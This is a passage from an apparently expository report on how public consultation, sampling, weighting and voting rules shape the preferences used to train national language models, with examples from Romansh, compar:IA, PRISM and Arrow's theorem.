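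Collecting this knowledge takes time from people who have little to spare. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, argues that the people with the knowledge to evaluate models in small languages are overstretched and have been pushed to the margins of the field. A Romansh teacher may get much the same request from a university, a broadcaster and a software company. The three organisations could share one set of questions and pay her to answer them.

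### Which form of the language to write

A project that collects Romansh has to decide which form of the language to collect. Romansh has five regional written forms. In 1982 a linguist created a sixth, Rumantsch Grischun, as a common standard, and the canton of Graubünden uses it for official texts. The forms differ even in the word for "I", which is *jeu* in Sursilvan, *eu* in Vallader and *jau* in Rumantsch Grischun. When the canton brought the common standard into primary schools, many parents objected, and most of the schools that had adopted it later returned to their regional form.

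If nobody decides which form of Romansh a model should write, it will tend to write the form it has seen most often in training. Engineers who collect mainly government documents will get a model that favors Rumantsch Grischun, while those who collect novels and local news will get more of the regional forms. A team might take a side in an old dispute without noticing. Worse, the model might mix the forms and produce sentences that don't match any variety of Romansh people use.

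Related languages add another risk. Antoine Bosselut of EPFL told Herzog (2025), in *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model*, that Apertus can learn Romansh from little data partly because it has also learned Italian, which is similar. This is a sensible way to make up for scarce texts, but the model may also fill gaps with Italian words or constructions that a German-speaking engineer could easily miss.

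A common standard lets developers pool scarce material and gives a federal office one text to check instead of five. Sutsilvan, the smallest regional form, has only about a thousand speakers, who could hardly write enough to train a model by themselves. But a child who learns Vallader at school needs the chatbot to correct her essay in Vallader. If it keeps changing *eu* to *jau*, it will teach her that her own spelling is wrong.

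Swiss German presents a different choice because it has no official spelling. People write it in private messages more or less as they speak it, and use standard German for letters and newspapers. A Zurich resident who greets the chatbot with *Grüezi* may like an answer in dialect, or may find it odd from a machine. Someone from Bern, where people say *Grüessech*, may not want an answer in Zurich dialect. Standard German is the safer default for official information, provided that the model understands questions in any dialect. Recordings and messages from every region are therefore useful even if the model never writes in dialect.

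Te Hiku faced a similar choice about speech. Duncan and colleagues consider recordings of four native speakers, born before 1930 and raised with little English at home, the most important part of their speech recognition test. They also included younger speakers but wanted the older sound as something for learners to aspire to. Most people likely to use the software learned Māori later in life or belong to a younger generation, so a test based only on the largest group of users would have given the elders' speech much less weight. The station's language experts chose this emphasis as part of a task the elders had given them.

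Separate versions sometimes take few enough resources that developers can avoid arguing over which dialect to use. The developers of a synthetic Māori voice started with one language expert from the Waikato-Maniapoto region and plan voices for other dialects, according to the Waikato Herald. A model for written Romansh would need much more material for each form, but it could at least answer in the form the user writes and ask when it cannot identify that form.

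Who decides what counts as correct Romansh could depend on what the model is used for. Graubünden's authorities already choose which form to use in their official documents, and a model that drafts those documents should use the same form. For schoolwork, stories and conversation, speakers of each regional form should decide what counts as correct. The developers would still need to ask speakers of all five regional forms, including the one with the fewest speakers.

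## Checking who took part

Votes, ratings and dialect words all come from the people who happened to take part. An organiser has to find out how those people differ from everyone else before describing a result as what the French prefer or the Swiss value.

Much of the difference comes from self-selection, the bias that arises when people decide whether to take part. Someone who enjoys trying out chatbots is more likely to hear of a voting site, visit it and come back. A retired farmer who has never used a chatbot may have firm views on how her town hall's chatbot should treat her, but she will probably never vote on the site.

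### Why more votes do not help

A bigger sample reduces errors due to chance, but it does not remove bias in how people joined. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal poll and predicted that President Roosevelt would lose the election. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had taken many of its addresses from lists of car owners and telephone subscribers, who were richer than most voters, and Roosevelt's opponents were also more likely to reply.

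The same thing can happen in an arena. Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a national chatbot should address strangers informally (answer A) or formally (answer B). Of the voters, 800 are under 35, an age group that makes up only 30% of the population.

| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 800 | 200 |
| Share of voters | 80% | 20% |
| Share of population | 30% | 70% |
| Prefer answer A | 70% | 40% |
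| Weight per voter | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 |

In the raw count, A wins with 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. Weighting means counting some participants' answers more and others' less so that the sample matches the population. With the weights in the last row, support for A falls to 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%.

If 100,000 people with the same mix of ages had voted, the raw result would still be 64%. Its usual margin of error would shrink from 3 percentage points to 0.3, making the wrong figure look more certain.

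Weighting has a price. The result now depends mostly on 200 older voters, each of whom counts more than nine times as much as a younger one, so a few unusual people among them can move it a long way. Statisticians express this loss as the effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give about the same precision. If *w* is the weight of each voter, the usual formula is

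*n*(effective) = (sum of all *w*)² / (sum of all *w*²)

For the example, this gives

1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) = 1,000,000 / 2,562.5 ≈ 390

The weighted result therefore has a margin of error of about 5 points, and true support for A could be anywhere from 44% to 54%. Informality looked like a clear winner at first, but the organiser now can't tell which answer most people prefer. Recruiting 300 younger and 700 older people from the start would have given the right mix without losing any precision.

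Weighting also requires assuming that the older people who voted resemble those who did not. If most of the 200 are retired engineers, the calculation counts their views as those of everyone over 35. The effective sample size does not reflect this problem, because it measures only how unequal the weights are. An organiser can weight only by traits that it asked about and whose distribution in the population it knows. Census data provides that distribution for age, but not for interest in testing chatbots.

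### Four ways to find participants

Organisers can open a website to everyone, use a paid panel, fill quotas or draw lots.

| Method | How people join | Who tends to be missing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open website | Anyone who hears of it can take part | People with little time or little interest in AI | Almost nothing per extra vote, once the site exists |
| Paid online panel | People who have signed up for paid studies choose this one | People who are offline, or who would never sign up | Low, mostly pay for a few minutes' work |
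| Quota sample | A survey firm fills a set number of places for each group | Much the same people as in a panel, but within each group | Somewhat higher, because some groups are hard to fill |
| Sortition | The organiser invites people by lot, then usually selects among those who accept | People who ignore the invitation or cannot spare the time | Highest, especially if participants meet |

A panel matched to the population on a few traits can still differ from it on others. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a survey of 2,002 people recruited through Prolific, the website that also supplied some of the Swiss respondents. Prolific matched them to the British population by age, gender and region, but 72.5% were in work, compared with roughly six in ten British adults. This could matter for a national model, since someone who uses a chatbot to write reports at the office may want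 something different from a pensioner asking about her heating allowance.

Quotas have the same limit. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a German survey with quotas for age, gender and education, describes its sample as representative only "with respect to these characteristics". Quotas should include the trait most likely to divide people on the question. In Switzerland this might be language region, which a survey firm used as a quota for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025). The firm found about 1,500 suitable people for each of two surveys, so a large Swiss sample balanced by language region is feasible.

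Random selection helps only if the list it draws from is complete. In *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021), the German polling institute forsa invited members of its online panel at random, each with an equal chance. The panel represented adults who use the internet at least occasionally, so the draw could not reach people who never go online. They may still have to deal with a model if a town hall uses one to answer its phone.

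Random selection from the whole population avoids incomplete lists but not self-selection. Fewer than one in a hundred of the text messages sent at random to recruit for Taiwan's 2024 assembly on information integrity received a valid response. The organisers could match participants to the population by gender, age and place of residence, but people who answer such a message are probably more interested in public affairs than those who don't.

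Costs differ mainly because of how much time participants give. Prolific's recommended pay is £9 an hour, according to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). At that rate, 1,000 people answering an eight-minute survey would cost £1,200 in pay. A hundred people meeting for 14 hours over a weekend would cost £12,600, plus rooms, travel, interpreters and facilitators. For a short survey, a quota sample is usually good enough. Drawing lots is worth the expense when participants will deliberate or decide, because it prevents an interest group from filling the seats with its own members.

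### Who votes on compar:IA

compar:IA is an open website, and because its team does not know voters' age, education or region, it cannot calculate weights like those in the example, however many votes it collects. Termignon and colleagues believe that their outreach through schools and other institutions reinforces the site's leaning towards people with an interest in AI.

Teachers who tell their pupils to vote bring in many who have no interest in AI. This may make the younger voters more typical of their age group, but it also makes voters as a whole younger. Suppose half of the first 250,000 votes went to the more concise answer, and students then added 150,000 votes, 65% of them for the concise answer. The overall figure would rise to about 56%, and it would look as if French taste had changed.

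Termignon and colleagues are considering optional questions about broad user categories or familiarity with AI. The answers would help, but people who volunteer their details may differ from those who don't. The team could also give the schools programme its own link and label the votes cast through it, without recording anything about individual pupils. Analysts could then leave those votes out and see whether the ranking changed.

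Another check would be to pay a quota sample of about 1,000 French adults to vote on the site in the usual way. If their votes ranked the models much as visitors' votes do on similar questions, the open site would be more trustworthy than its critics suppose. If the rankings differed, the team would know which models or topics to be careful about. Until then, the votes are evidence of what compar:IA's visitors prefer, but only weak evidence of what French people in general prefer.

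### Who answered the Swiss survey

EPFL and its partners publish no breakdown by age, region or language for the 163 respondents to the survey on the Swiss AI Charter. Some came through a university laboratory, and such laboratories tend to recruit many students, so the sample may well be younger and better educated than the Swiss population. The team could partly correct for this by weighting the responses if it recorded age and education, but it reports no weights.

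Small language groups are harder to represent. About Switzerland's *Allegra! A look at Romansh, Switzerland's fourth language* (2024) reports that 0.5% of the population named Romansh as one of their main languages in 2021. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Languages* (2026) gives 0.4% for 2024. At 0.5%, even a random sample of 163 people would probably include at most one Romansh speaker, with a 44% chance of including none. One person can't represent a language community, and weighting the responses can't change that. A random sample would need about 10,000 people to include 50 Romansh speakers.

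The better solution is to deliberately recruit more of them and then weight their answers down in the national result. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 100 Romansh speakers instead of the expected five. Each of them gets a weight of 0.05 and everyone else a weight of about 1.11. The formula gives an effective sample size of 909, so the national figure loses about a tenth of its precision, and the organiser can now report what Romansh speakers think. Their own result would have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is wide but still useful.

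The organiser would have to look beyond Graubünden, because almost 40% of Romansh speakers live outside the canton. About Switzerland also notes that all Romansh speakers speak another national language. Many could therefore answer a survey in German without anyone noticing that they speak Romansh, so the questionnaire has to include a question about whether they do.

The sample may also be missing a much larger group, residents whose main language is not one of the four national ones. Swissinfo's *English and other foreign languages on rise in Switzerland* reports that they made up 24% of permanent residents in 2023, so a representative sample of 163 would include about 39 of them. The published survey questions are in English. If respondents also had to answer in English, the survey would have been easier for an English-speaking researcher than for a Portuguese-speaking hotel worker or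 an elderly farmer who speaks only German.

These gaps are unlikely to overturn the finding that most people accept the charter's general principles, since hardly anyone in the survey rejected them. They matter more for how respondents ranked the principles, and would matter a great deal on any question where regions or generations disagree.

### How the choice of participants changes the winner

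Biased samples matter because people want different things from a chatbot. The main evidence for this comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. Unlike compar:IA, PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

Participants first answered questions about their background and what they wanted from AI. They then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" and continued with the model they rated highest. The researchers told the models to limit answers to 50 words so that long answers would not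 have an advantage.

The researchers then ranked the models using everybody's ratings and compared this ranking with those for particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Results also depended on the subject, as one model did well on controversial topics but poorly when people could talk about anything.

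Chance may account for part of these shifts. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top ten models often changed from one draw to the next. The matched samples for Britain and the United States needed at least 300 people each, which left at most 900 for the rest of the world, so the groups from single regions were not large.

A second analysis is closer to the decision a government faces. The researchers let a small group choose its favourite model and calculated how well that model would suit other people. They repeated this many times with groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the matched samples, and with groups of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over.

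Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the American sample, groups of men also made choices that suited the population less well than those of mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white Americans worse. An organiser who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have judged the all-white groups to be better.

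PRISM's participants all spoke English and did paid studies on Prolific, and they were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population. When Kirk and colleagues compared the matched samples with recent census data, they found that even these were somewhat skewed, and they could only partly correct this. At the time, Prolific offered such samples only for Britain and the United States, so a Swiss or Danish organiser could not have bought one there. The models in the study are long out of date, so their rankings no longer matter, but there is no obvious reason why newer models would have made people's tastes more alike.

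### Large and small differences in newer studies

Newer studies have covered more people and other tasks, with mixed results. The largest is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, with 23,404 British and American participants and 28 models. The researchers planned recruitment around 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, so they could analyse each group's preferences. With so many people, chance should affect a group's ranking much less than it did in PRISM.

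Differences within a country can matter as much as differences between countries. People's values varied widely within each of the five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, so a sample of secular Parisians would not represent France even if all of them were French.

Other studies found little difference between groups. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), people compared marketing ideas written by language models, and the ratings were much the same across age groups from 25 to 64. But most models scored within 0.15 of the average on the Bradley–Terry scale, so they would win at most about 54 of 100 votes against an average model. If the models are that similar, no age group can have a strong favourite. Ratings from the youngest and oldest groups differed more, but each group gave fewer than 200 ratings, so chance could explain the differences.

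*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar pattern for persuasiveness. The ranking by people aged 18 to 30 scored 0.98 for agreement with the overall ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was still 0.93 for people in their sixties, but it fell to 0.78 for those over 70. The oldest group's ranking may differ because their tastes differ or because 58 people are too few for a stable result. They also had almost no influence on the overall ranking. Organisers who want to know what people over 70 think will have to recruit more of them.

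*HumT DumT* (2025), a re-analysis of PRISM, shows a limit of demographic weighting. It measured how human-like the models' answers sounded and found that people generally preferred the less human-like ones, with no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. Yet *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses what the same 1,500 participants wrote in their own words, found that some wanted a human-like chatbot and others objected to one.

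If this disagreement does not follow age or gender, adjusting a sample for them will not correct the result. The organiser would have to ask participants about whatever does divide them, perhaps how lonely they are or what they use a chatbot for. People in a perfectly representative sample would still disagree. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being chosen over three others.

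For a national model, it seems reasonable to worry less about who is in the sample when people judge tone or marketing copy than when they judge answers on disputed values. The organiser can test this by comparing the main groups' answers. If young and old voters in a reasonably large sample agree on a question, having too many young voters does little harm to the result on that question.

### Participants who use a chatbot to answer

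Recruiting the right people is no use if a chatbot answers for them. Paid participants have a reason to copy a chatbot's answers if they earn the same either way. This is especially likely when they are asked to write reasons or propose rules, because writing takes effort and a chatbot produces plausible text in seconds. Participants who vote between two answers could also paste both into a chatbot and ask which is better, and developers who trained on those votes would be training their model on another model's choices instead of people's.

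Ordinary attention checks do little against this. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of people's willingness to donate their chatbot conversations, asked participants to recall the chatbot's topic (Swiss ballot initiatives), and seven failed. Such a question catches people who click through without reading, but a chatbot given the text will answer correctly.

Kirk and colleagues asked PRISM's participants at the start not to submit text written by a language model. Such a request is easy to make and may deter honest people who had not thought about it, but it doesn't prove that participants complied. An organiser can also hold some sessions in person or by video and compare the answers with those collected online. If the online answers are more uniform and better punctuated, a language model probably wrote some of them.

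Banning all use of chatbots would create a new bias. A Portuguese-speaking father in Graubünden might use one to translate his own opinion into German, and excluding him would remove the kind of person such surveys tend to miss. It would be better to let people answer in their own language, ask whether they had help and what it was for, and reject only answers whose opinions came from the chatbot.

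### Simulated respondents

Some researchers want to replace survey participants with language models. They describe a person to the model, for example a 70-year-old widow in Lyon who votes for the left, and ask it to answer the survey as she would. The model can do this thousands of times for very little money, and the researchers don't have to recruit anyone.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes the early evidence as mixed. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues found that a model given such descriptions produced answers that correlated with those of the matching human groups. The same year, Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions differed substantially from those of American demographic groups, even when the researchers told a model which group to imitate. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues found that models generally do not react to changes in a question's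 wording as people do. An organiser who tested a charter survey on simulated residents could therefore easily miss people's tendency to agree with whatever sounds reasonable.

Newer tests suggest that models exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares simulated answers with those in two long-running surveys, one American and one international. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. At 100%, everyone with the same politics would give the same answer. For confidence in banks, the share was about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in a model. Three of the models tested exaggerated differences in this way for nearly all of the 32 combinations of question and country.

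*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) gives an example that suggests how this happens. The model was simulating a married, non-religious professional man over 65 from Western Europe. It reasoned that Western Europeans tend to support gender equality, so he would think children benefit when their mothers work. Such men are divided on this question. The paper also found that the model's claims differed by more than 60% between groups for every demographic trait examined. This shows that the model's answers depend on the description, but it does not show that the differences are accurate.

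Exaggeration of this kind is worst for minorities. A model asked to answer as 100 Romansh speakers would probably have nearly all of them demand a Romansh school, because that is what people expect of Romansh speakers. The answers would leave out the father who would prefer German for the sake of his daughter's career, and the organiser would wrongly conclude that the community was united. The error would also be hard to notice, because checking simulated answers requires real answers from the same group, and these are scarcest for the smallest groups. No published test seems to have covered a community as small as this one.

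A middle way is to start from real answers and let a model only rewrite them. *PLURAL* (2026) takes responses from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. A model turns them into realistic requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, for preference training. The first version has about 500,000 examples for 20 countries. Training on them brought models closer to the countries' survey profiles, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than with the best alternatives.

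In a blind test, 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan judged that the resulting answers represented their national values better. With fewer than 60 people per country on average, the test shows little about minorities there. A national survey of 1,000 Swiss people would include only about five Romansh speakers. A model could turn their answers into thousands of training examples, but this would add no new opinions. The approach is still more defensible than pure simulation, because each example comes from a real person's answer.

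Simulated respondents could help an organiser find confusing questions or test the software before the public takes part, but they should not count as participants because the model will not affect them. A survey gives an institution some legitimacy by giving the people the model will affect a chance to object.

### What an organiser should publish

Readers can judge a consultation's participants only if the organiser publishes some basic figures:

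- how people joined, what they earned and in which languages they could answer
- how many people the organiser invited, how many began, how many dropped out and how many it excluded for each reason
- the make-up of the sample beside that of the population, at least by age, gender, education, region and main language
- how familiar participants were with AI
- the results before and after weighting, with the weights and the effective sample size
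- the result for each main group, with the number of people in it
- who could not have taken part, such as people without internet access

Most of the information needed to check who took part fits on a page. The Swiss study *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* reports that 2,318 people began its first survey, 566 dropped out and 238 failed the attention check. That left 1,514, so about a third of those who started are missing from the results. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) has a table of its 282 participants, which shows that 22% had a technical background and 60% had heard of AI but could not have explained it to an expert. Neither compar:IA nor the Swiss charter survey has such a table.

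Exclusions need care because they can remove opinions along with careless answers. *AI-Ethics by Design* excluded 104 of its 1,204 respondents because they had rated every proposed AI system equally. This made sense for its method, which measures preferences. In a consultation on a national model, however, the same rule would remove everyone who considers all the options equally good or bad. If that group were nearly 9% of respondents, as it was in this study, it would be too large to drop without reporting it.

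Publishing results by group can also expose individuals. If a survey has only one Romansh speaker, a table of answers by language reveals how that person answered. The organiser can withhold the answers of any group with fewer than, say, ten people, but should still publish the group's size so that readers don't mistake one person's opinion for the whole community's.

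## Combining answers that disagree

Participants will give conflicting answers no matter how carefully an organiser chooses the participants, so developers need an aggregation rule, which turns their answers into one ranking, text or behaviour. Two sensible rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose 100 people who match the Danish population on every trait decide what the national model should suggest when a kindergarten asks for a weekly menu. Menu A has pork dishes and no alternative. Menu B has pork dishes and always a second choice. Menu C has no pork. In this invented vote, people rank the menus in only two ways:

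| | 55 people | 45 people |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B |
| Second choice | B | C |
| Last choice | C | A |

If people vote on two menus at a time, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. An option that beats every rival one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such votes in eighteenth-century France.

His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda counted points instead. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none:

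- A: 55 × 2 = 110
- B: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145
- C: 45 × 1 = 45

B now wins easily because nobody ranks it last. The 55 put A one place above B, while the 45 put A two places below B. The Borda count treats the bigger gap as a stronger preference, but this is only a guess, because rankings do not measure how much anyone cares.

If the organiser drops menu C, A beats B by 55 to 45 under both rules. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and C was nobody's first choice. Whoever decides whether to offer a pork-free menu can therefore decide which of the other two wins.

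### The rule hidden in preference training

Developers who train a model on pooled votes use an aggregation rule even if they never choose one. They usually begin by scoring each answer with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind compar:IA's ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

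The software adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the votes, so an answer that wins more often on average gets a higher score. In the menu example, B wins 72.5% of its comparisons, A 55% and C 22.5%. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C.

According to these scores, B should beat A in 63% of comparisons, but A won 55%. A single score per menu cannot reproduce all three results, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score.

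The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and software that can give every answer any score. Real training only approximates these conditions, and departing from them can change the winner.

The choice of pairs is one example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. If A and B appear equally often, A wins as long as C makes up less than a tenth of the answers. Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, so a model that happened to write many pork-free menus would help B win. Developers can give less weight to near-duplicates, but they then have to decide which answers count as similar.

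Another assumption is that the software can score each answer independently. A real scoring model uses the same parameters for every answer, so changing one score also affects others. Researchers have constructed cases in which such a model ranks one answer above another even though every voter preferred the second.

Some developers also replace the individual votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first, which reverses the result of fitting the individual votes.

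Borda also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. The 55 could make A, their favourite, win by pretending to prefer C, the pork-free menu they dislike, to B. A would still have 110 points, but C would have 100 and B only 90.

Researchers disagree about whether standard training is wrong to follow Borda. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should return whatever the majority prefers, and criticise standard training for failing to do so. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda more sympathetically as a rule that favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones, though critics find its winners bland. For a kindergarten, B seems the better result, because every child can eat and the majority loses little. But B won because C was also an option, and developers should not rely on that kind of luck.

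### What Arrow's theorem implies

It is natural to look for a rule without such flaws. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow showed that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
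- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Borda breaks the last condition, since removing C changes the order of A and B. Majority voting on pairs breaks the second. In the classic example, three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The menu votes contain no such cycle, so majority voting ranks those options A, B, C.

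The theorem therefore does not show that every vote goes wrong, that all rules are equally bad or that consulting the public is pointless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), some scholars conclude that government by the will of the people is an illusion, while others reply that no rule should have to meet all the conditions. The economist Eric Maskin takes the second view in slides published by ICMS, a mathematics centre in Edinburgh. He considers the last condition too strict and argues that Borda is the only rule that satisfies a weaker version along with several other standard requirements.

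For a national model, Arrow's theorem mainly means that developers must give up at least one condition and should say which. They can also ask people to grade each answer on a common scale, as PRISM's participants did with sliders, instead of only ranking the answers. The theorem then no longer rules out a consistent method. But Arrow himself doubted that anyone could compare the strength of different people's feelings, and one parent may say "terrible" where another would say "not ideal".

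Another possibility is to choose the answer by lottery. A maximal lottery, the rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend, gives each answer a probability so that no other mixture of answers would beat this one on average. In the circular example, each option gets a probability of one third. If one option beats all the others, it is always chosen, so every kindergarten in the menu example would receive menu A. A training method called Nash learning approximates this rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of this work is still in preprints and is not settled practice. A public service would also have to explain why two towns that asked the same question got different answers.

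### Votes that miss how much people care

Counting votes does not measure how much an answer matters to each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. If their votes train the chatbot to mention the grant less, the wealthier students save a few seconds of reading, while poorer students may not find out how they can afford college.

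Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can get. They assume every person gets between 0 and 1 units of satisfaction from each answer. Distortion is the highest average satisfaction a model could achieve divided by the average the trained model achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average satisfaction that was possible.

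The researchers also assume that people sometimes choose the answer they like less, especially when their preference is slight. A number, β, measures how reliably they choose the answer they prefer. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If the difference is only 0.2, they pick the one they prefer 73% of the time.

When each person votes once, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

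(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get only about 40% of the satisfaction they could have had, however many vote. The proof uses a small minority that badly wants one answer and a large majority that slightly prefers any of the others. It balances the two groups so that every pair of answers splits the votes evenly, and no method can then identify the answer the minority wants.

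Nash learning achieves this lower limit. Standard preference training does worse, with a distortion between 2.5 and 6.4 at β = 5 if training can change the model freely. Developers normally restrict how far training moves the model from its starting point, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β or, for some ways of choosing the pairs, have no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues add that arenas rank models with the same formula, so the top model may be much less useful to the average visitor than one further down. Their example is the American Chatbot Arena, but the point applies equally to compar:IA.

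The researchers constructed these worst cases, and nobody has measured how close a national model comes to them. It would also be a mistake to always favor the people with the strongest feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and voters who knew that intensity counted would have a reason to exaggerate.

An easier improvement is to collect more than one vote from each person. With only one vote each, a public that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what types of voter there are and how many of each. A site without accounts could get this information by linking the votes from a single visit without recording who the visitor is.

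### When the same people always lose

Losing a single vote is rarely a serious injustice, but it matters more if the same people lose every time. Suppose two countries each vote on ten questions about a chatbot's behaviour, and every result is 60% to 40%. In the first country, opinion divides differently on each question, so the average person is on the winning side six times. In the second, the same 60% agree on every question, so they win all ten votes and the other 40% win none.

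On average, people in both countries get what they want on six questions out of ten, and the two lists of results would look identical. Only records that link each person's or group's answers across questions would show the difference. Organisers could publish how often each main group was on the winning side.

Training can make the problem worse by turning a narrow majority into a nearly uniform model. In the standard method, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

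old probability × e^(training strength × score)

Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of voters prefer the first. The difference between their scores is ln(60 / 40) ≈ 0.41. With a training strength of 1, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time. This rises to 88% with a strength of 5 and 98% with a strength of 10. At that point the model almost never gives the answer that 40% of voters preferred, and the engineer who set the strength may never have thought of it as a political decision.

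### Agreement across groups and protected rights

One remedy is to adopt only what every main group can accept, which Polis's consensus score measures. In the menu example, an organiser would ask people which menus they would accept. If most of the 55 said yes to B, it would be the only menu acceptable to both groups, and it would win whether or not C was on the list. Switzerland has a similar rule for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters.

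As with Polis, a small group can block what most people want. Somebody also has to define the groups, and a division by region would not protect Muslim parents scattered across the country.

Protected rights remove some questions from the vote. A charter could require the model to answer Romansh speakers in Romansh even if every German speaker thought this was a waste of money. Such a rule protects small groups in a way no voting method can, since half a percent of the population will lose whenever the larger number of votes wins. But each additional right leaves the public less to decide, and voters will find it hard to correct a bad one.

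### Separate settings

A model could also give different people different answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "steerable" if it faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. A Catholic kindergarten and one with many Muslim children could each choose a perspective and receive suitable menus.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much users can gain when a model knows which group it is serving. Suppose half of all users want one answer, the other half want another, and neither half gets anything from the other's choice. Any single answer, or any random mixture of the two, gives people only half of the possible satisfaction on average, while a model that knows which half it is serving can satisfy everyone.

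Groups overlap, because someone can be young, Muslim and from Jutland at the same time. Training a separate model for every combination of ten such traits could require 1,024 models, most with hardly any votes. Brodkey and colleagues instead use each person's vote to update the settings for every group that person belongs to. Their method then combines these settings into one policy that serves every group about as well as Nash learning serves the whole population.

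The researchers tested the method by simulating one vote per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The group that fared worst had a distortion of 1.08 with separate settings and 1.28 with Nash learning. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst case, which suggests that ordinary disagreements about taste cause much less distortion than the bounds allow. Their other test used ratings that a language model had invented. Neither test involved disputed values, on which groups may disagree more.

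A group that makes up 0.5% of the population also requires a total sample of votes roughly a hundred times as large as a group that makes up half of it for the same precision, unless the organiser deliberately recruits more of the smaller group's members. The method helps only if group membership is related to what a person wants. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it is not, no method can guarantee better results than a single answer for everyone.

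The main objection concerns how the model identifies who is asking. A state chatbot that guessed its users' religion would alarm people, and it would often be wrong about individuals. A Romansh-speaking father who preferred a German school, for example, would get the answer his language association wants him to have. It is therefore better to let users and institutions choose their own setting. Even then, Halpern and colleagues note, an assistant that always agrees with its user may narrow what the user reads and reinforce existing opinions.

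Developers also need to check that a setting has the effect its name describes. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on decisions by organisations and found that, in one area, models with very different scores for following an organisation's values made similarly accurate decisions. A model might likewise produce a few suitable menus without applying the kindergarten's reasons, then fail on the first unusual request.

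### Several views, or none

A model can also describe the disagreement instead of resolving it. Sorensen and colleagues use the term "Overton pluralism" for answers that contain every reasonable view, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. If someone asked whether a woman should give up her job to look after her father, such a model would explain the case for family duty, the case for her career and perhaps arrangements that respect both.

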